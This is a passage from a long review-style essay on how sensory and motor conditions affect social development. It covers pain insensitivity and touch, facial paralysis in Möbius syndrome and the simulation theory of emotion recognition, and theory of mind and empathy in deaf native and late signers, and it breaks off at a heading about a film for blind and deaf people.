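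NGF also supports nerve cells inside the brain. Mice without its receptor lack certain cells in the basal forebrain that are important for attention, learning and memory. Human patients probably lack them too, although a post-mortem examination of one patient in the 1960s found no obvious abnormality. Indo attributes the children's emotional and learning problems to missing cells in the brain. A child who gets few signals from the body might well become impulsive, without gut feelings to restrain them, but Indo's explanation makes these children weaker evidence for that.

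Another difficulty is intellectual disability, which is common in the NTRK1 form but varies in severity. A child who struggles to follow a game or a conversation may avoid other children for that reason alone. The children also grow up with repeated fevers, fractures and hospital stays, and many injure themselves. Their parents presumably have to restrain them more than other parents restrain their children, which could itself provoke tantrums.

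Comparing patients with different levels of intellect would help identify the cause of the social problems. If the cause is the loss of body signals, patients with normal intellect should have these problems too, because they lack the same nerves. If only patients with intellectual disability have them, the brain is the more likely cause. Missing pain is not enough to produce this behaviour, since people with the PRDM12 form of pain insensitivity have normal intellect and a full range of emotions. However, they keep more of their other body signals, including itch and, in most cases, normal sweating.

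### Can children do without touch?

People often say that a child can grow up well without sight or hearing but not without touch. McGlone similarly calls maternal touch a necessity and compares it to a vitamin. On this account, babies seek out their mothers because they have an innate desire for stimulation of their C-tactile fibres. Children who get too little of this stimulation are more likely to develop insecure attachments and to have trouble coping with stress.

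Much of the human evidence on touch comes from neglected children, especially those who spent their early years in Romanian orphanages. Many of them were impulsive and had intellectual and social difficulties. But besides being touched little, they had few people to talk to them, play with them, comfort them or notice what they wanted, and any of these deprivations could have harmed their social development. Their skin also worked normally. Blind or deaf children lack a sense but usually have a family, so comparing them with these neglected children cannot show that touch matters more than sight or hearing.

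Research on premature babies also doesn't separate the effect of touch from other influences. McGlone cites a study by Weiss and colleagues in which babies whose mothers touched them in more stimulating ways had better visual-motor skills at one year. Mothers who touch their babies more may also talk to them more, and a livelier baby may invite more touch. Holding a premature baby against a parent's bare skin, which appears to improve health and attachment, also provides warmth and a familiar voice.

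Animal experiments can control more of these factors. McGlone cites Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered dummy rather than a wire one that gave milk. This is good evidence that soft contact is rewarding in itself, but not that it is enough for normal development, because monkeys that grew up with only a cloth dummy still became socially abnormal adults. *Oxytocin is implicated in social memory deficits induced by early sensory deprivation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) linked early sensory loss in mice to later problems with social memory. The study involved the infraorbital nerve, which serves the whiskers. Mice use their whiskers to explore and recognise things, so damage to this nerve would take away far more than the pleasure of gentle touch.

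Unlike the orphans, the Swedish carriers had families, but they have fewer of the C-tactile fibres that respond to affectionate touch. As adults, they enjoy slow stroking less than other people, yet they show no sign of the orphans' severe difficulties. This suggests that the orphans suffered mainly from the lack of people to care for them, not from too little stimulation of these fibres. The evidence is only modest because the carriers still have some C-tactile fibres and nobody has measured their early attachment.

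These studies also don't show that a child could do without touch altogether. The patients can all feel someone holding them, because their fast touch fibres work at least fairly well. Even those with the NTRK1 form, who have lost the most thin fibres, have a normal sense of touch, vibration and position, according to Indo. Being held by a parent could therefore still comfort them through pressure, movement and the knowledge that someone is there.

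## Möbius syndrome: a face that cannot move

Möbius syndrome mainly restricts the signals a person can send, unlike blindness and insensitivity to pain, which restrict the signals a person receives. A baby with the syndrome can see a parent smile, hear the parent's voice and feel the parent's touch, but usually cannot smile back.

The syndrome begins early in pregnancy, when the nerves for the face and for sideways eye movement fail to develop properly. The facial nerves also control the muscles that close the eyes and shape the lips for speech. The resulting paralysis usually affects both sides of the face, though doctors now also diagnose the syndrome when only one side is paralyzed. The paralysis does not get worse with age, and many people can make small movements, such as a slight puckering of the mouth.

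Other common problems include difficulty swallowing and moving the tongue, poor coordination, club feet, and missing or underdeveloped fingers (Bate, Cook and colleagues, 2013, *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*). Most people with the syndrome have normal intelligence. About 9 to 15% have a mild intellectual disability (Nicolini, Manini and colleagues, 2019, *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy*).

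### Reading faces by copying them

When people see a happy face, the muscles that raise the corners of their own mouth contract slightly within about 300 to 400 milliseconds. An angry face has a similar effect on the brow muscles. Psychologists call this facial mimicry, and it is usually too faint to notice.

Supporters of embodied simulation think that mimicry helps us recognise expressions. On their account, when we see a smile, our motor system copies it, the copy produces a trace of happiness, and we conclude from that feeling that the other person is happy. If they are right, people who have never been able to smile should be worse at recognising smiles, or at least slower.

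However, Ghislandi (2023) explains in *The Role of Sensorimotor Simulation in Emotion Recognition* that simulation might require only activity in the brain, without any facial movement. In Möbius syndrome the main damage is in the brainstem and nerves, so motor regions higher in the brain might still prepare a smile that never reaches the face. Most researchers in this field assume that these regions do not, because a person who has never smiled has had no chance to learn which commands produce a smile. If that assumption is wrong, studies of people with the syndrome can show whether we need to move our own faces to read other people's expressions, but they cannot rule out simulation within the brain.

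### The first studies

In 1984, Giannini and colleagues tested one woman with Möbius syndrome, who had above-average intelligence and no perceptual problems. They showed her videotapes of people playing slot machines for one of three jackpots, and she had to work out from each player's face which jackpot was at stake. All 300 people in the comparison group managed this, but she could not do it at all. She also said she could not interpret facial expressions in everyday life.

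Calder and colleagues (2000) found much milder problems in three people. None had difficulty naming basic emotions in photographs. On a harder test, which used computer-blended faces that mixed two easily confused emotions, one person did poorly, one was on the borderline and one did as well as other people. The researchers suggested that any difficulty might come from the participants' limited eye movements, which make it harder to look around a face.

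In 2010 Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto published a much larger study. In it, 37 adults with Möbius syndrome and 37 without it looked at 42 photographs of faces online and chose the emotion each one showed from a list. The two groups were equally accurate. Among the people with the syndrome, those who reported being better at making expressions were no better at recognising them.

This is good evidence that people can recognise clear expressions without being able to make them. But the participants had unlimited time to study each photograph, whereas real expressions are often faint and brief. Nobody examined the participants in person, so some may have had milder paralysis than others.

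### Face blindness or face paralysis?

Bate and colleagues tested six people in more detail, including one who had taken part in Calder's study. They used tests of basic and blended expressions and the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, in which participants see only the eye region and choose between words such as "panicked" and "playful". They compared each of the six with eight people of similar age and intelligence.

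Five of the six had some difficulty with expressions, but only three had a low total score on any of the three tests. Of the other two, one had trouble only with blended expressions of anger. The other scored 9 out of 10 for happy faces, which counted as impaired because everyone in his comparison group had scored 10, and he had more trouble with sadness.

| Person | Facial movement | Basic expressions (out of 60) | Blended expressions (out of 120) | Eyes test (out of 36) | Matching faces by identity |
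|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB1 | Slight puckering of the mouth | 43 | 91* | 16* | Impaired |
| MB2 | Slight, on one side of the mouth | 41 | 83 | 19 | Normal |
| MB3 | None | 39* | 97* | 20* | Impaired |
| MB4 | Slight puckering of the mouth | 51 | 110 | 26 | Normal |
| MB5 | Can smile and move the forehead | 45 | 88* | 24 | Impaired |
| MB6 | A small wrinkle beside the mouth | 45 | 110 | 25 | Impaired |

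Participants who could move their faces more did not always recognise expressions better, which counts against paralysis as the cause of the difficulties. MB5 could smile, purse his lips and move his forehead, but he recognised only 2 of 20 blended expressions of anger. MB6 could barely move his face and had normal totals.

All three people with low totals also had trouble matching pictures of the same person's face, which should not require copying expressions. Some also did badly on simple visual tasks, such as judging whether two lines were the same length. This suggests a more general problem with seeing, or with seeing faces. Bate and colleagues note that poor eye movements and poor vision in infancy could have left these people with less experience of looking at faces.

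MB4 did well on all the expression and face-identity tests, although she had difficulty telling drawings of real objects from drawings of invented ones. She told the researchers that she had always been extremely interested in faces, and they noticed that she looked at their faces for an unusually long time. Perhaps this interest gave her practice that others had missed, but people who read faces easily may also enjoy looking at them more.

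Bate and colleagues also asked participants to imagine expressions and answer questions such as whether the nostrils widen. Only MB2 did poorly, and he had as much trouble imagining ordinary objects. People who have never made an angry face can therefore know what one looks like.

### Children's faces and bodily responses

Adults with Möbius syndrome have had decades to find other ways of reading faces, so studying children might reveal more about the effect of paralysis. Nicolini and colleagues studied nine children with the syndrome, aged four to eight, and 15 children without it. They showed each child cartoon faces and asked which one was happy, sad, angry, scared or "just alright". The eight children with the syndrome who completed this test averaged 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the children without it.

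This is a large gap, but the children with the syndrome were almost a year younger on average, which matters a good deal at this age. Two of them had also been slow to develop in other ways.

The study mainly aimed to measure bodily responses to emotion. The children watched happy, sad and frightening cartoons while a thermal camera recorded the temperature at the tip of the nose. Stress tends to narrow the blood vessels there and cool the nose, while relaxation tends to warm it. Nicolini and colleagues expected weaker temperature changes in the children who could not move their faces.

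The planned comparison found no difference between the groups. Nicolini and colleagues then compared how much the temperature of the nose had changed, regardless of whether it had warmed or cooled. The change averaged 0.15°C in the children with the syndrome and 0.26°C in the others, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Running a second analysis after the first finds no difference makes a chance finding more likely. The size of a child's response was also not reliably related to how well the child recognised emotions.

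De Stefani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Nicolini's study, tested older children, averaging about nine years old. Eight children with the syndrome and 18 without it watched neutral faces gradually take on an expression and pressed a key as soon as they recognised it. The two groups were equally fast. The children with the syndrome were 92% accurate and the others 97%, but there were only ten test faces, so the gap is about half an answer per child.

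The older children evidently had much less trouble than the younger ones. They may have caught up with age, as many blind children do on theory-of-mind tasks. But De Stefani and colleagues also required good scores on a reasoning test and used moving photographs of real faces instead of drawings. Only a study that follows the same children over several years could show how much they improve.

A second experiment tested 13 children with the syndrome and 16 without it. The children with the syndrome had slightly cooler facial skin when they saw emotional faces than when they saw neutral ones, while the other children had slightly warmer skin. The difference was about an eighth of a degree. Facial temperature is a questionable measure of emotion here, because a paralysed face may have different blood flow and its muscles may produce less heat, whatever the child is feeling.

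De Stefani and colleagues measured how much each child's heart rate rose and fell with breathing, which reflects the activity of a nerve that calms the body. The children with Möbius syndrome had less of this variation at rest, but their hearts did not respond differently to the emotional faces, although the theory would lead one to expect a difference. The difference at rest could have many causes, including the stress of living with a medical condition.

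### Two people who read faces normally

By this time, supporters of simulation could argue that the tests on which adults had done well were too easy. Vannuscorps and colleagues therefore chose five tasks that supporters had named as ones where simulation should help, or that were known to reveal slight difficulties. Participants had to

- name expressions that appeared for only 150 milliseconds
- name expressions that appeared for one second
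- recognise emotions in video clips, some of them only faintly expressed
- judge complex states of mind from the eyes alone
- tell genuine smiles from fake ones.

Vannuscorps and colleagues tested eleven people with Möbius syndrome and a comparison group of 25 highly educated young adults. They were looking for anyone with the syndrome who did well on all five tasks. A score counted as normal if it was no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average.

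Two of the eleven met this standard on every task. One of them could move the corners of the mouth only slightly and had some movement in the upper eyelids. When the two tried to imitate six basic expressions, they made much the same small movements each time, and people who watched videos of them could not tell which expression they were attempting. Yet when reading faces, they tended to make the same mistakes as everyone else, which suggests they were using similar visual clues.

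The other nine missed the cutoff on at least one task, but many ordinary people would too. Roughly one ordinary person in five would miss it on any single task, so if a person's scores on the five tasks were unrelated, about two-thirds would miss it at least once. The scores are probably related, so the true share would be lower but still substantial.

Seven of the nine were at least as bad at recognising individual faces or hearing emotion in a voice as they were at reading expressions, and those with poorer visual perception tended to do worse with expressions. Vannuscorps and colleagues concluded that the difficulty with expressions came at least partly from problems with vision or thinking, and that people don't need to simulate an expression to read it well.

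### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the reviewers' comments on this study with replies from Vannuscorps and colleagues. The reviewers doubted that many researchers believed simulation was strictly necessary. People can learn to distinguish thousands of species of bird without imitating any of them, so a child with a paralysed face could presumably learn to distinguish expressions the same way. According to the reviewers, more recent theories allow for this. In these theories, an infant smiles, the parent smiles back, and the infant gradually learns to connect the feeling of its own smile with the sight of someone else's. A child who never smiles does not form this connection and has to rely on vision.

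Vannuscorps and colleagues replied that prominent papers do describe simulation as essential for fast and accurate recognition in difficult cases. They also accused some of their opponents of citing poor performance in people with paralysis as support for simulation while explaining away good performance as compensation. The complaint is fair, because unless supporters of simulation say in advance what compensation should look like, no result from people with Möbius syndrome could count against the theory.

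The reviewers also questioned how much two exceptional people could prove. The two had the highest scores of all the participants with the syndrome on three of the five tasks, so perhaps they were naturally gifted at reading faces and would have done even better with working facial muscles. Vannuscorps and colleagues answered that a gifted person should do unusually well on other tasks too, but these two were no better at recognising individual faces or emotional voices than at reading expressions. This makes a natural gift less likely, though someone could have a talent for expressions alone.

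One reviewer, Adrienne Wood, who has written in support of simulation, pressed for a comparison of the groups as a whole. Vannuscorps and colleagues at first declined because they wanted to know whether normal performance was possible, not how common it was. They eventually added the comparison and found no reliable difference between the groups on four of the expression tasks, after adjusting for performance on the face-identity and voice tasks. Too few people had completed the remaining expression task to compare the groups on it. With only eleven participants, the comparison could easily have missed a modest deficit.

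### Evidence for a slight deficit

Two later studies found such a deficit. In *Inability to move one's face dampens facial expression perception* (2023), Japee, Jordan and colleagues measured how strong an expression had to be before a person could detect it. They used still faces, moving faces, and bodies that expressed emotion through posture and movement.

People with the syndrome needed stronger expressions than other people to detect emotion in faces, but detected it in bodies equally well. A later review, Japee (2024), *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, adds that they were less sensitive to facial motion but could match faces by identity and perform other demanding visual tasks. A general problem with vision or face perception would have affected those tasks too. The study is therefore the best evidence so far that the paralysis itself, or something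 closely connected with it, makes expressions harder to read.

*Sensitivity to Basic Emotional Expressions and the Emotion Perception Space* (De Stefani and Sessa, 2023) compared 11 people who had the syndrome with 33 who did not. When shown faces, those with the syndrome judged sadness, fear, anger and disgust to be less intense, and they distinguished less sharply between these emotions. Most of them showed this tendency individually, so the result was not due to a few very poor performers.

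A low intensity rating is not necessarily a mistake, because an expression in a photograph has no correct intensity. People who express themselves mainly through voice and gesture may think that a face on its own reveals less about what someone feels. But this would not explain why the participants in Japee's study failed to detect faint expressions.

The studies' findings are more consistent than their titles imply. Most adults with Möbius syndrome recognise clear expressions when they have plenty of time. Difficulties are more common with faint or mixed expressions, and are worse in people who also have vision problems. Even on hard tasks, a few people with the syndrome do as well as anyone else. Woloszyn, Hohol and Winkielman (2026) still list research on the syndrome among the main evidence for simulation. That research supports the claim that moving one's face may help in recognising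 expressions, but it is evidence against such movement being necessary.

### Other explanations for the deficit

Nicolini and colleagues suggest that people who get no visible response from a child may become less expressive themselves. The child would then see fewer expressions and get less practice at reading them, so the deficit could arise without any failure of simulation. This explanation fits Japee's results quite well, since people with Möbius syndrome would still see plenty of faces and moving bodies.

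Experiments on people with ordinary faces can avoid this problem, because their participants have had normal practice. In some, volunteers bite on a pen so that they cannot mimic what they see, which has made happy faces harder to recognise. But the results are inconsistent. *Inducing a Concurrent Motor Load Reduces Categorization Precision for Facial Expressions* (Ipser and Cook, 2016) lists several ways of interfering with the face that did not impair recognition, including chewing gum and clenching the teeth. In one experiment, a gel that restricted facial movement improved performance.

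Japee describes a study of people with Bell's palsy, a sudden paralysis that usually affects one side of the face. They were slower than others to recognise expressions, but not to recognise individual faces. Unlike people with Möbius syndrome, they grew up able to move their faces, so a childhood lack of practice cannot explain the difference.

Brain recordings offer some evidence that people with Möbius syndrome use a different brain pathway to read faces. In *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, people without the syndrome had more activity in regions that help plan movement and in a region that responds to moving faces, while people with it relied more on regions along the underside of the brain that process visual form. *Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions* found that people with the syndrome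 had weaker links between the regions that control and feel the face and those that process the sight of faces.

One would expect these differences if people with the syndrome compensate by relying on vision. But they do not prove that the movement regions help people without the syndrome to recognise expressions. Those regions may be active because someone who has just recognised a smile is preparing to return it, which a person who cannot smile has little reason to do.

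### People born without arms

People born without arms provide a similar test for actions. In earlier experiments, Vannuscorps and colleagues found that these people understood hand actions as quickly and accurately as other people, made the same kinds of errors and used very similar brain networks. They cited this as further evidence that people can understand an action from vision alone.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza's later experiment with moving dots complicated this conclusion, because the participants had relatively more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions. The first few people tested had not shown this difficulty, which is a reason for caution about the two people with Möbius syndrome who did well on every task.

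People born without arms may have done many of the same things in other ways, such as writing with a foot, so they could simulate the purpose of an action, if not the exact movement. Someone with a paralysed face can express joy by laughing or waving their arms. A version of simulation theory that counted any equivalent action would be much harder to test with either group.

People without arms had trouble with other people's arms but not other people's legs, and people with paralysed faces had trouble with other people's faces but not their bodies. Less practice at seeing expressions could explain the trouble with faces, but lack of practice wouldn't explain the trouble with arms, because people without arms see other people's arms as often as anyone does. Never having watched arms of their own might explain the trouble with arms, but a similar explanation wouldn't work for faces, because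 hardly anyone spends much time watching their own face. Simulation is the simplest explanation that covers both results, though two small and subtle effects are not enough to settle the matter.

### Living with a still face

People rely on one another's faces in almost every conversation. A listener who does not smile at a joke can seem bored or unfriendly, and one who does not look upset at bad news can seem cold. People with Möbius syndrome may give these impressions even when they are amused or concerned.

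Bogart and Matsumoto asked 37 adults with the syndrome and 37 without it about their social lives and well-being. These were probably the same volunteers as in the recognition study. Newswise reports that the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or satisfaction with life, but that people with the syndrome had lower social competence. The researchers thought this was probably because other people misinterpreted them.

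That explanation is plausible, but the survey could not confirm it because it did not find out how other people saw the participants. Many people with the syndrome also have difficulty speaking clearly, which can make conversation harder. Slight trouble reading faint expressions might contribute too, although the participants had been as good as other people at recognising clear ones.

The finding of ordinary well-being may not apply to everyone with the syndrome. The researchers recruited participants through the Moebius Syndrome Foundation, and people who join such an organisation may have more support than others. An earlier study by Briegel found that people with the syndrome were more inhibited and introverted, felt more inadequate and were less satisfied with life. The 2015 paper *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions Involving People* suggests that differences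 in sample size, in questionnaires and in how cultures treat disability might explain the conflicting results.

Many people with the syndrome make up for their still faces by using tone of voice, gestures and posture to show emotion, making eye contact to appear confident, or telling people how they feel. The 2015 paper reports that training in such strategies improved rapport between people with the syndrome and those they talked to. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty is in conveying feelings, and that people can learn to do so without facial expressions.

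Parents usually respond to a baby's expressions by copying and exaggerating them, for example raising their eyebrows and smiling broadly when the baby smiles. De Stefani and colleagues describe research in which mothers of babies with a cleft lip copied their babies' expressions less than other mothers did, and the babies in turn became less expressive. Something similar could happen with a baby whose face does not move at all, but the two conditions differ enough that this is a guess.

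Fraiberg's work with blind babies suggests a remedy. She taught mothers to look for feelings in their babies' hands, and parents of a baby with Möbius syndrome could look for them in its voice, breathing and movements. A baby with Möbius syndrome has an advantage over a blind baby because it can see its parents' response.

### Is autism common?

Some researchers have reported that autism is unusually common in people with Möbius syndrome. Johansson and colleagues, for example, described autism spectrum disorders in a study of 25 people with the syndrome. In 2010 Briegel and colleagues argued that the link was weaker than researchers had thought, and Nicolini and colleagues put the share of people diagnosed with autistic-like behaviour at 0 to 5%. The lower estimates are close to the rate of autism in the general population.

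Autism is difficult to diagnose in children with Möbius syndrome for much the same reason as in blind children. Clinicians look for a limited range of facial expressions and unusual eye contact, and Möbius syndrome causes both even in children who are interested in other people. Speech problems and intellectual disability can make a child seem even more withdrawn. A fair assessment would have to rely more on whether the child tries to share things with others by voice, gesture or touch.

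Some people with the syndrome have autism, and the brainstem disturbance that damages the facial nerves might also contribute to that. The still face itself probably does not cause autism, because autism should then be common even among people whose only serious problem is the paralysis, and the lower estimates make that unlikely.

### Empathy, helping and moral judgement

Recognising an expression is only one part of cognitive empathy. Someone who misses a faint look of disappointment on a friend's face may be very concerned once the friend mentions it. The low scores in the studies of Möbius syndrome are therefore weak evidence that people with the condition lack concern for others.

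The studies of children come closer to measuring affective empathy, because they recorded how the body responded to someone else's emotion. Nicolini and colleagues also tried a more direct measure, asking the children how each cartoon had made them feel, but most did not answer. De Stefani and colleagues mention earlier research in which children with more heart-rate variation at rest showed more empathic concern or helped more. The children with the syndrome had less variation, but a link found in other children does not establish that these children were less caring.

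The survey of adults does not fill this gap because it measured social competence, which includes being at ease in company and making oneself understood, and a kind person can find both difficult. Bogart and Matsumoto write that many people with the condition "live professionally and personally successful lives", which would be surprising if the syndrome often left people indifferent to others. But their remark is a general observation, not a measurement of moral motivation.

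A fairer test would leave faces out. In Landmann and colleagues' experiment with blind people, participants listened to stories of misfortune and rated how they felt. That method would suit people with Möbius syndrome just as well. Researchers could also give them the chance to make some sacrifice to spare someone an unpleasant experience, as Hartmann and colleagues did in their study of painkillers. Spoken stories could test moral judgement too.

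A baby with Möbius syndrome misses few of the innate social rewards. It cannot get a smile by smiling first, and it misses any feeling that comes from moving its own face, but it can still cry for comfort and get a response from a parent. Even a perfectly normal result would therefore not show that children can become caring without these rewards.

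## Born deaf or deafblind: when early language is missing

A baby born deaf can see a parent's face and feel their touch, but misses the sound of their voice. Many deaf babies also miss early language, which hearing babies pick up from the talk around them. Only 5 to 10% of deaf children have deaf parents who sign (Gagne and Coppola, 2017, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*). The others have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent in a sign language.

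Comparing two groups of deaf children can therefore help separate the effects of deafness from those of late access to language. Deaf children of signing parents, called native signers, see language from birth. Many deaf children of hearing parents first meet a full sign language at school and are called late signers. If late signers have trouble with something that native signers do easily, deafness alone cannot be the cause.

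The two groups differ in other ways too. Deaf parents know from experience how to get a deaf child's attention, while many hearing parents had never met a deaf person before their child. Many studies include children who lost their hearing after birth but before they learned to speak.

### False beliefs in native and late signers

*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) describes an influential 1995 study of deaf children's theory of mind by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal. They tested 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13. The children watched two versions of the Sally-Anne story acted out with toys while an interpreter signed and spoke. Only 35% passed both, although the children had normal nonverbal intelligence and hearing children usually pass at about four. Two of the children had deaf signing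 parents, and both did well.

Peterson and Siegal followed this up by giving three false-belief tasks to native signers, late signers and children with milder hearing loss who had grown up with speech. Teachers rated the three groups' language skills as about equal, but late signers passed only about half as many tasks as native signers.

Late signers might still have failed because they could not follow the stories, so *Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal, 2002) used pictures. In one, reeds hide the end of a boy's fishing line. The child being tested lifts a flap and finds that the boy has caught an old boot. The child then chooses one of four small pictures for the empty thought bubble above the boy's head, and the right answer is a fish.

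| Children | Number | Average age | False-belief score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peterson and Siegal's follow-up* | | | *out of 3* |
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing children | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |
| *Woolfe and colleagues* | | | *out of 2* |
| Late signers | 32 | 6 years 10 months | 0.34 |
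| Native signers | 19 | 5 years 11 months | 1.42 |
| Hearing four-year-olds | 20 | 4 years 4 months | 1.30 |
| Hearing three-year-olds | 20 | 3 years 7 months | 0.35 |

Woolfe and colleagues also compared 12 native and 12 late signers who had similar scores for their age on a test of British Sign Language grammar. The native signers averaged 1.58 and the late signers 0.17, so the late signers' current grammar cannot explain their difficulty. Woolfe and colleagues think the late signers had difficulty because they had missed years of conversation about what people think and want.

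The native signers in this study were about a year and a half older than the hearing four-year-olds they matched, so they may have had a slight delay. Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight and found no delay in those with deaf parents, who did as well as hearing children of the same age. Deaf children of hearing parents were behind, whether they used speech or American Sign Language.

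Language from birth may not be enough if conversation later becomes difficult. Meristo and colleagues tested deaf children in Estonia who had grown up signing with their parents. Some went to schools that taught in both sign and speech, and others to schools that taught only in speech and often relied on lip-reading. Children taught in both scored 82% on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, the same as hearing children, while those taught only in speech scored 56%. The schools may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

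Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, can give deaf children earlier access to speech. In one of Peterson's studies, 8% of children who received implants between the ages of two and five passed every false-belief task, compared with 71% of younger hearing children. Meristo and Surian contrast this with a study by Peters and colleagues of 25 children who received implants at about twelve months. These children had caught up with hearing children in language and scored almost the same on a six-item theory-of-mind scale (3.80 against 3.96).

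The delay may begin before children can answer questions. Meristo and colleagues tracked where ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, just under two years old, looked as they watched a character search for something. The deaf toddlers, all from hearing families, did as well as the hearing toddlers when the character's belief was true but worse when it was false. This suggests that the delay isn't due only to difficulty understanding the experimenter's questions. But the sample was tiny, and researchers still disagree about whether toddlers' eye movements show that they understand belief.

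### Two generations of Nicaraguan signers

Late signers are usually children, so they might just need more time. Researchers could test this in Nicaragua, where the first school for deaf students opened in the 1970s. Its pupils had no shared language and created a simple system of signs, which children who arrived in the 1980s and 1990s developed into a full language. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, explains how Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two generations. The first was older and had more experience of other people, but the second had a richer language.

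Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency* describes how Pyers and Senghas showed both groups a picture version of the Sally-Anne story with two boys. Participants chose between an ending in which the returning boy looked for the toy where he had left it and one in which he looked in the new place. Only people who used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing passed, and all of them were in the younger group.

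Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs, apparently by mixing with younger ones, and their false-belief scores had improved. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, conclude that language drives the development of a mature theory of mind, beyond the effect of social experience. The retest is better evidence for this than a single comparison of the generations because it followed the same people. But it cannot show whether the new signs themselves helped or whether the signers benefited from richer conversations in general.

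The improvement may also have been limited. Gagne and Coppola tested six signers from the first generation. Five of them had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier and had not improved since. In one task, participants discovered that a matchbox held a key, then earned money if they correctly predicted whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or with a padlock. Only one of the six signers passed, and three passed a similar task with fake cookies.

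Gagne and Coppola also tested four deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language. These "homesigners", aged 26 to 35, communicated with their hearing families in gestures they had invented. None passed either false-belief task. But they did as well as the other groups on a version of the false-photograph task and could work out what another person saw from a different position, so their difficulty seems specific to beliefs.

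Lack of language may not be the whole explanation. Gagne and Coppola gave the same tasks to eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, and only three passed the matchbox task and four passed the cookie task. Perhaps school teaches people to handle this kind of puzzle. Chance could also explain the difference between the homesigners and the Spanish speakers, since there were only four homesigners.

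For the question of values, the homesigners' everyday behaviour matters more than their test scores. Gagne and Coppola report that the homesigners readily engaged with familiar and unfamiliar people and showed no sign of social impairment. The observation is informal, but it suggests that people who struggle to reason about false beliefs can still enjoy company and want to take part in other people's lives.

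### Late signers in the scanner

A late signer might do badly on a false-belief task because of the test's demands or because their understanding of false beliefs developed late. To distinguish these explanations, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) studied the right temporoparietal junction in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*. In young children, this brain region responds to many kinds of information about people. As they grow, it responds less to facts such as someone's appearance and becomes more specialised for information about people's thoughts.

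The researchers spent four years recruiting 33 children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve had first seen it between the ages of three months and seven years, and the others had signed from birth. In the scanner, the children watched signed stories about people's thoughts, people's appearance and relationships, or physical events. Only eight late signers and 16 native signers provided usable scans.

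The region responded strongly to stories about thoughts in both groups. In late signers it also responded strongly to stories about appearance and relationships, as it does in younger children. On a scale where a higher score means greater specialisation for thoughts, late signers averaged 26 and native signers 55. Children who had waited longer for sign language tended to score lower.

This makes it less likely that late signers merely have trouble with the wording of tests. Their brains responded normally to the stories about thoughts but differently to the other stories about people. But the scores did not predict how well individual children did on theory-of-mind tasks. Late signers had also caught up on ordinary false-belief questions in sign, answering 80% correctly against 82%.

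Among 36 adults, the age at which they first saw sign language made no difference to this specialisation. The delay in the brain may therefore be temporary, at least when children get access to language within a few years. But the adults and children were different people, so the study cannot show that late signers catch up.

### Sharing feelings and helping

Theory of mind is only part of caring about others. In two studies, parents answered questions about their young children's empathy more than once. The questionnaire covered affective empathy, with items such as "When another child cries, my child gets upset too", as well as whether the child pays attention to people's feelings and tries to comfort or help them.

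*The Developmental Trajectory of Empathy and Its Association with Early Symptoms* (Tsou, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Dutch-speaking children with cochlear implants and 272 hearing children, all aged one to five at the start. Parents reported similar affective empathy and attention to feelings in the two groups at all four yearly assessments. At the last two, the children with implants helped and comforted others somewhat less, but many families had dropped out by then.

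*Empathy Development in Preschoolers With/Without Hearing Loss* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in 129 deaf or hard-of-hearing and 121 hearing children in China. The difference in helping was small. At first, the deaf and hard-of-hearing children averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the hearing children averaged 0.96. About a year later, the averages were 1.10 and 1.13.

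Parents may misjudge what their children feel, so direct observation is valuable. *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents* (Netten, Rieffe and colleagues, 2015) compared 122 deaf or hard-of-hearing children with 162 hearing children, with an average age of about 12. The deaf and hard-of-hearing children rated themselves lower on understanding others' feelings and wanting to help. When an adult in the room acted out an emotional event, they watched more closely than the hearing children but offered less support.

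Someone who did not care would have little reason to watch so closely. A deaf child who sees an adult wince may have missed the remark or noise that explains it, and may not know what help would be welcome. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that deaf children help less because complex social situations are harder for them to understand. But the children also rated their own wish to help lower, which fits this explanation less well unless they were judging themselves by how often they help.

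These findings do not show that deafness itself reduces helping. Most of the children in the two preschool studies were learning speech through implants or hearing aids, which work poorly in a noisy playground. Comparing native and late signers would be as useful here as it was for understanding false beliefs. If native signers helped as much as hearing children, late access to language would be a more likely cause of reduced helping than deafness itself.

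### Guilt and moral judgement

*Preliminary findings on associations between moral emotions and social behavior* describes staged events in which children aged one to five failed at a task or broke a toy. Children with cochlear implants showed less shame or guilt than hearing children, and also less pride when they succeeded. A weaker conscience would not explain the difference in pride. Shame, guilt and pride all depend on knowing how other people will judge what one has done, which children learn partly from praise and scolding that a deaf child may not hear.

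The scanning study by Richardson and colleagues also included questions about moral judgement. When the stories were in sign language, late signers got 70% right and native signers 91%. When the researchers used pictures with very little language, the groups scored about the same (74% and 73%). Late signers seem able to make such judgements, but do not always make them when the relevant facts come in a signed story. Only 12 late signers took part, and the questions measured moral judgement rather than motivation.

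### One film for blind and deaf people

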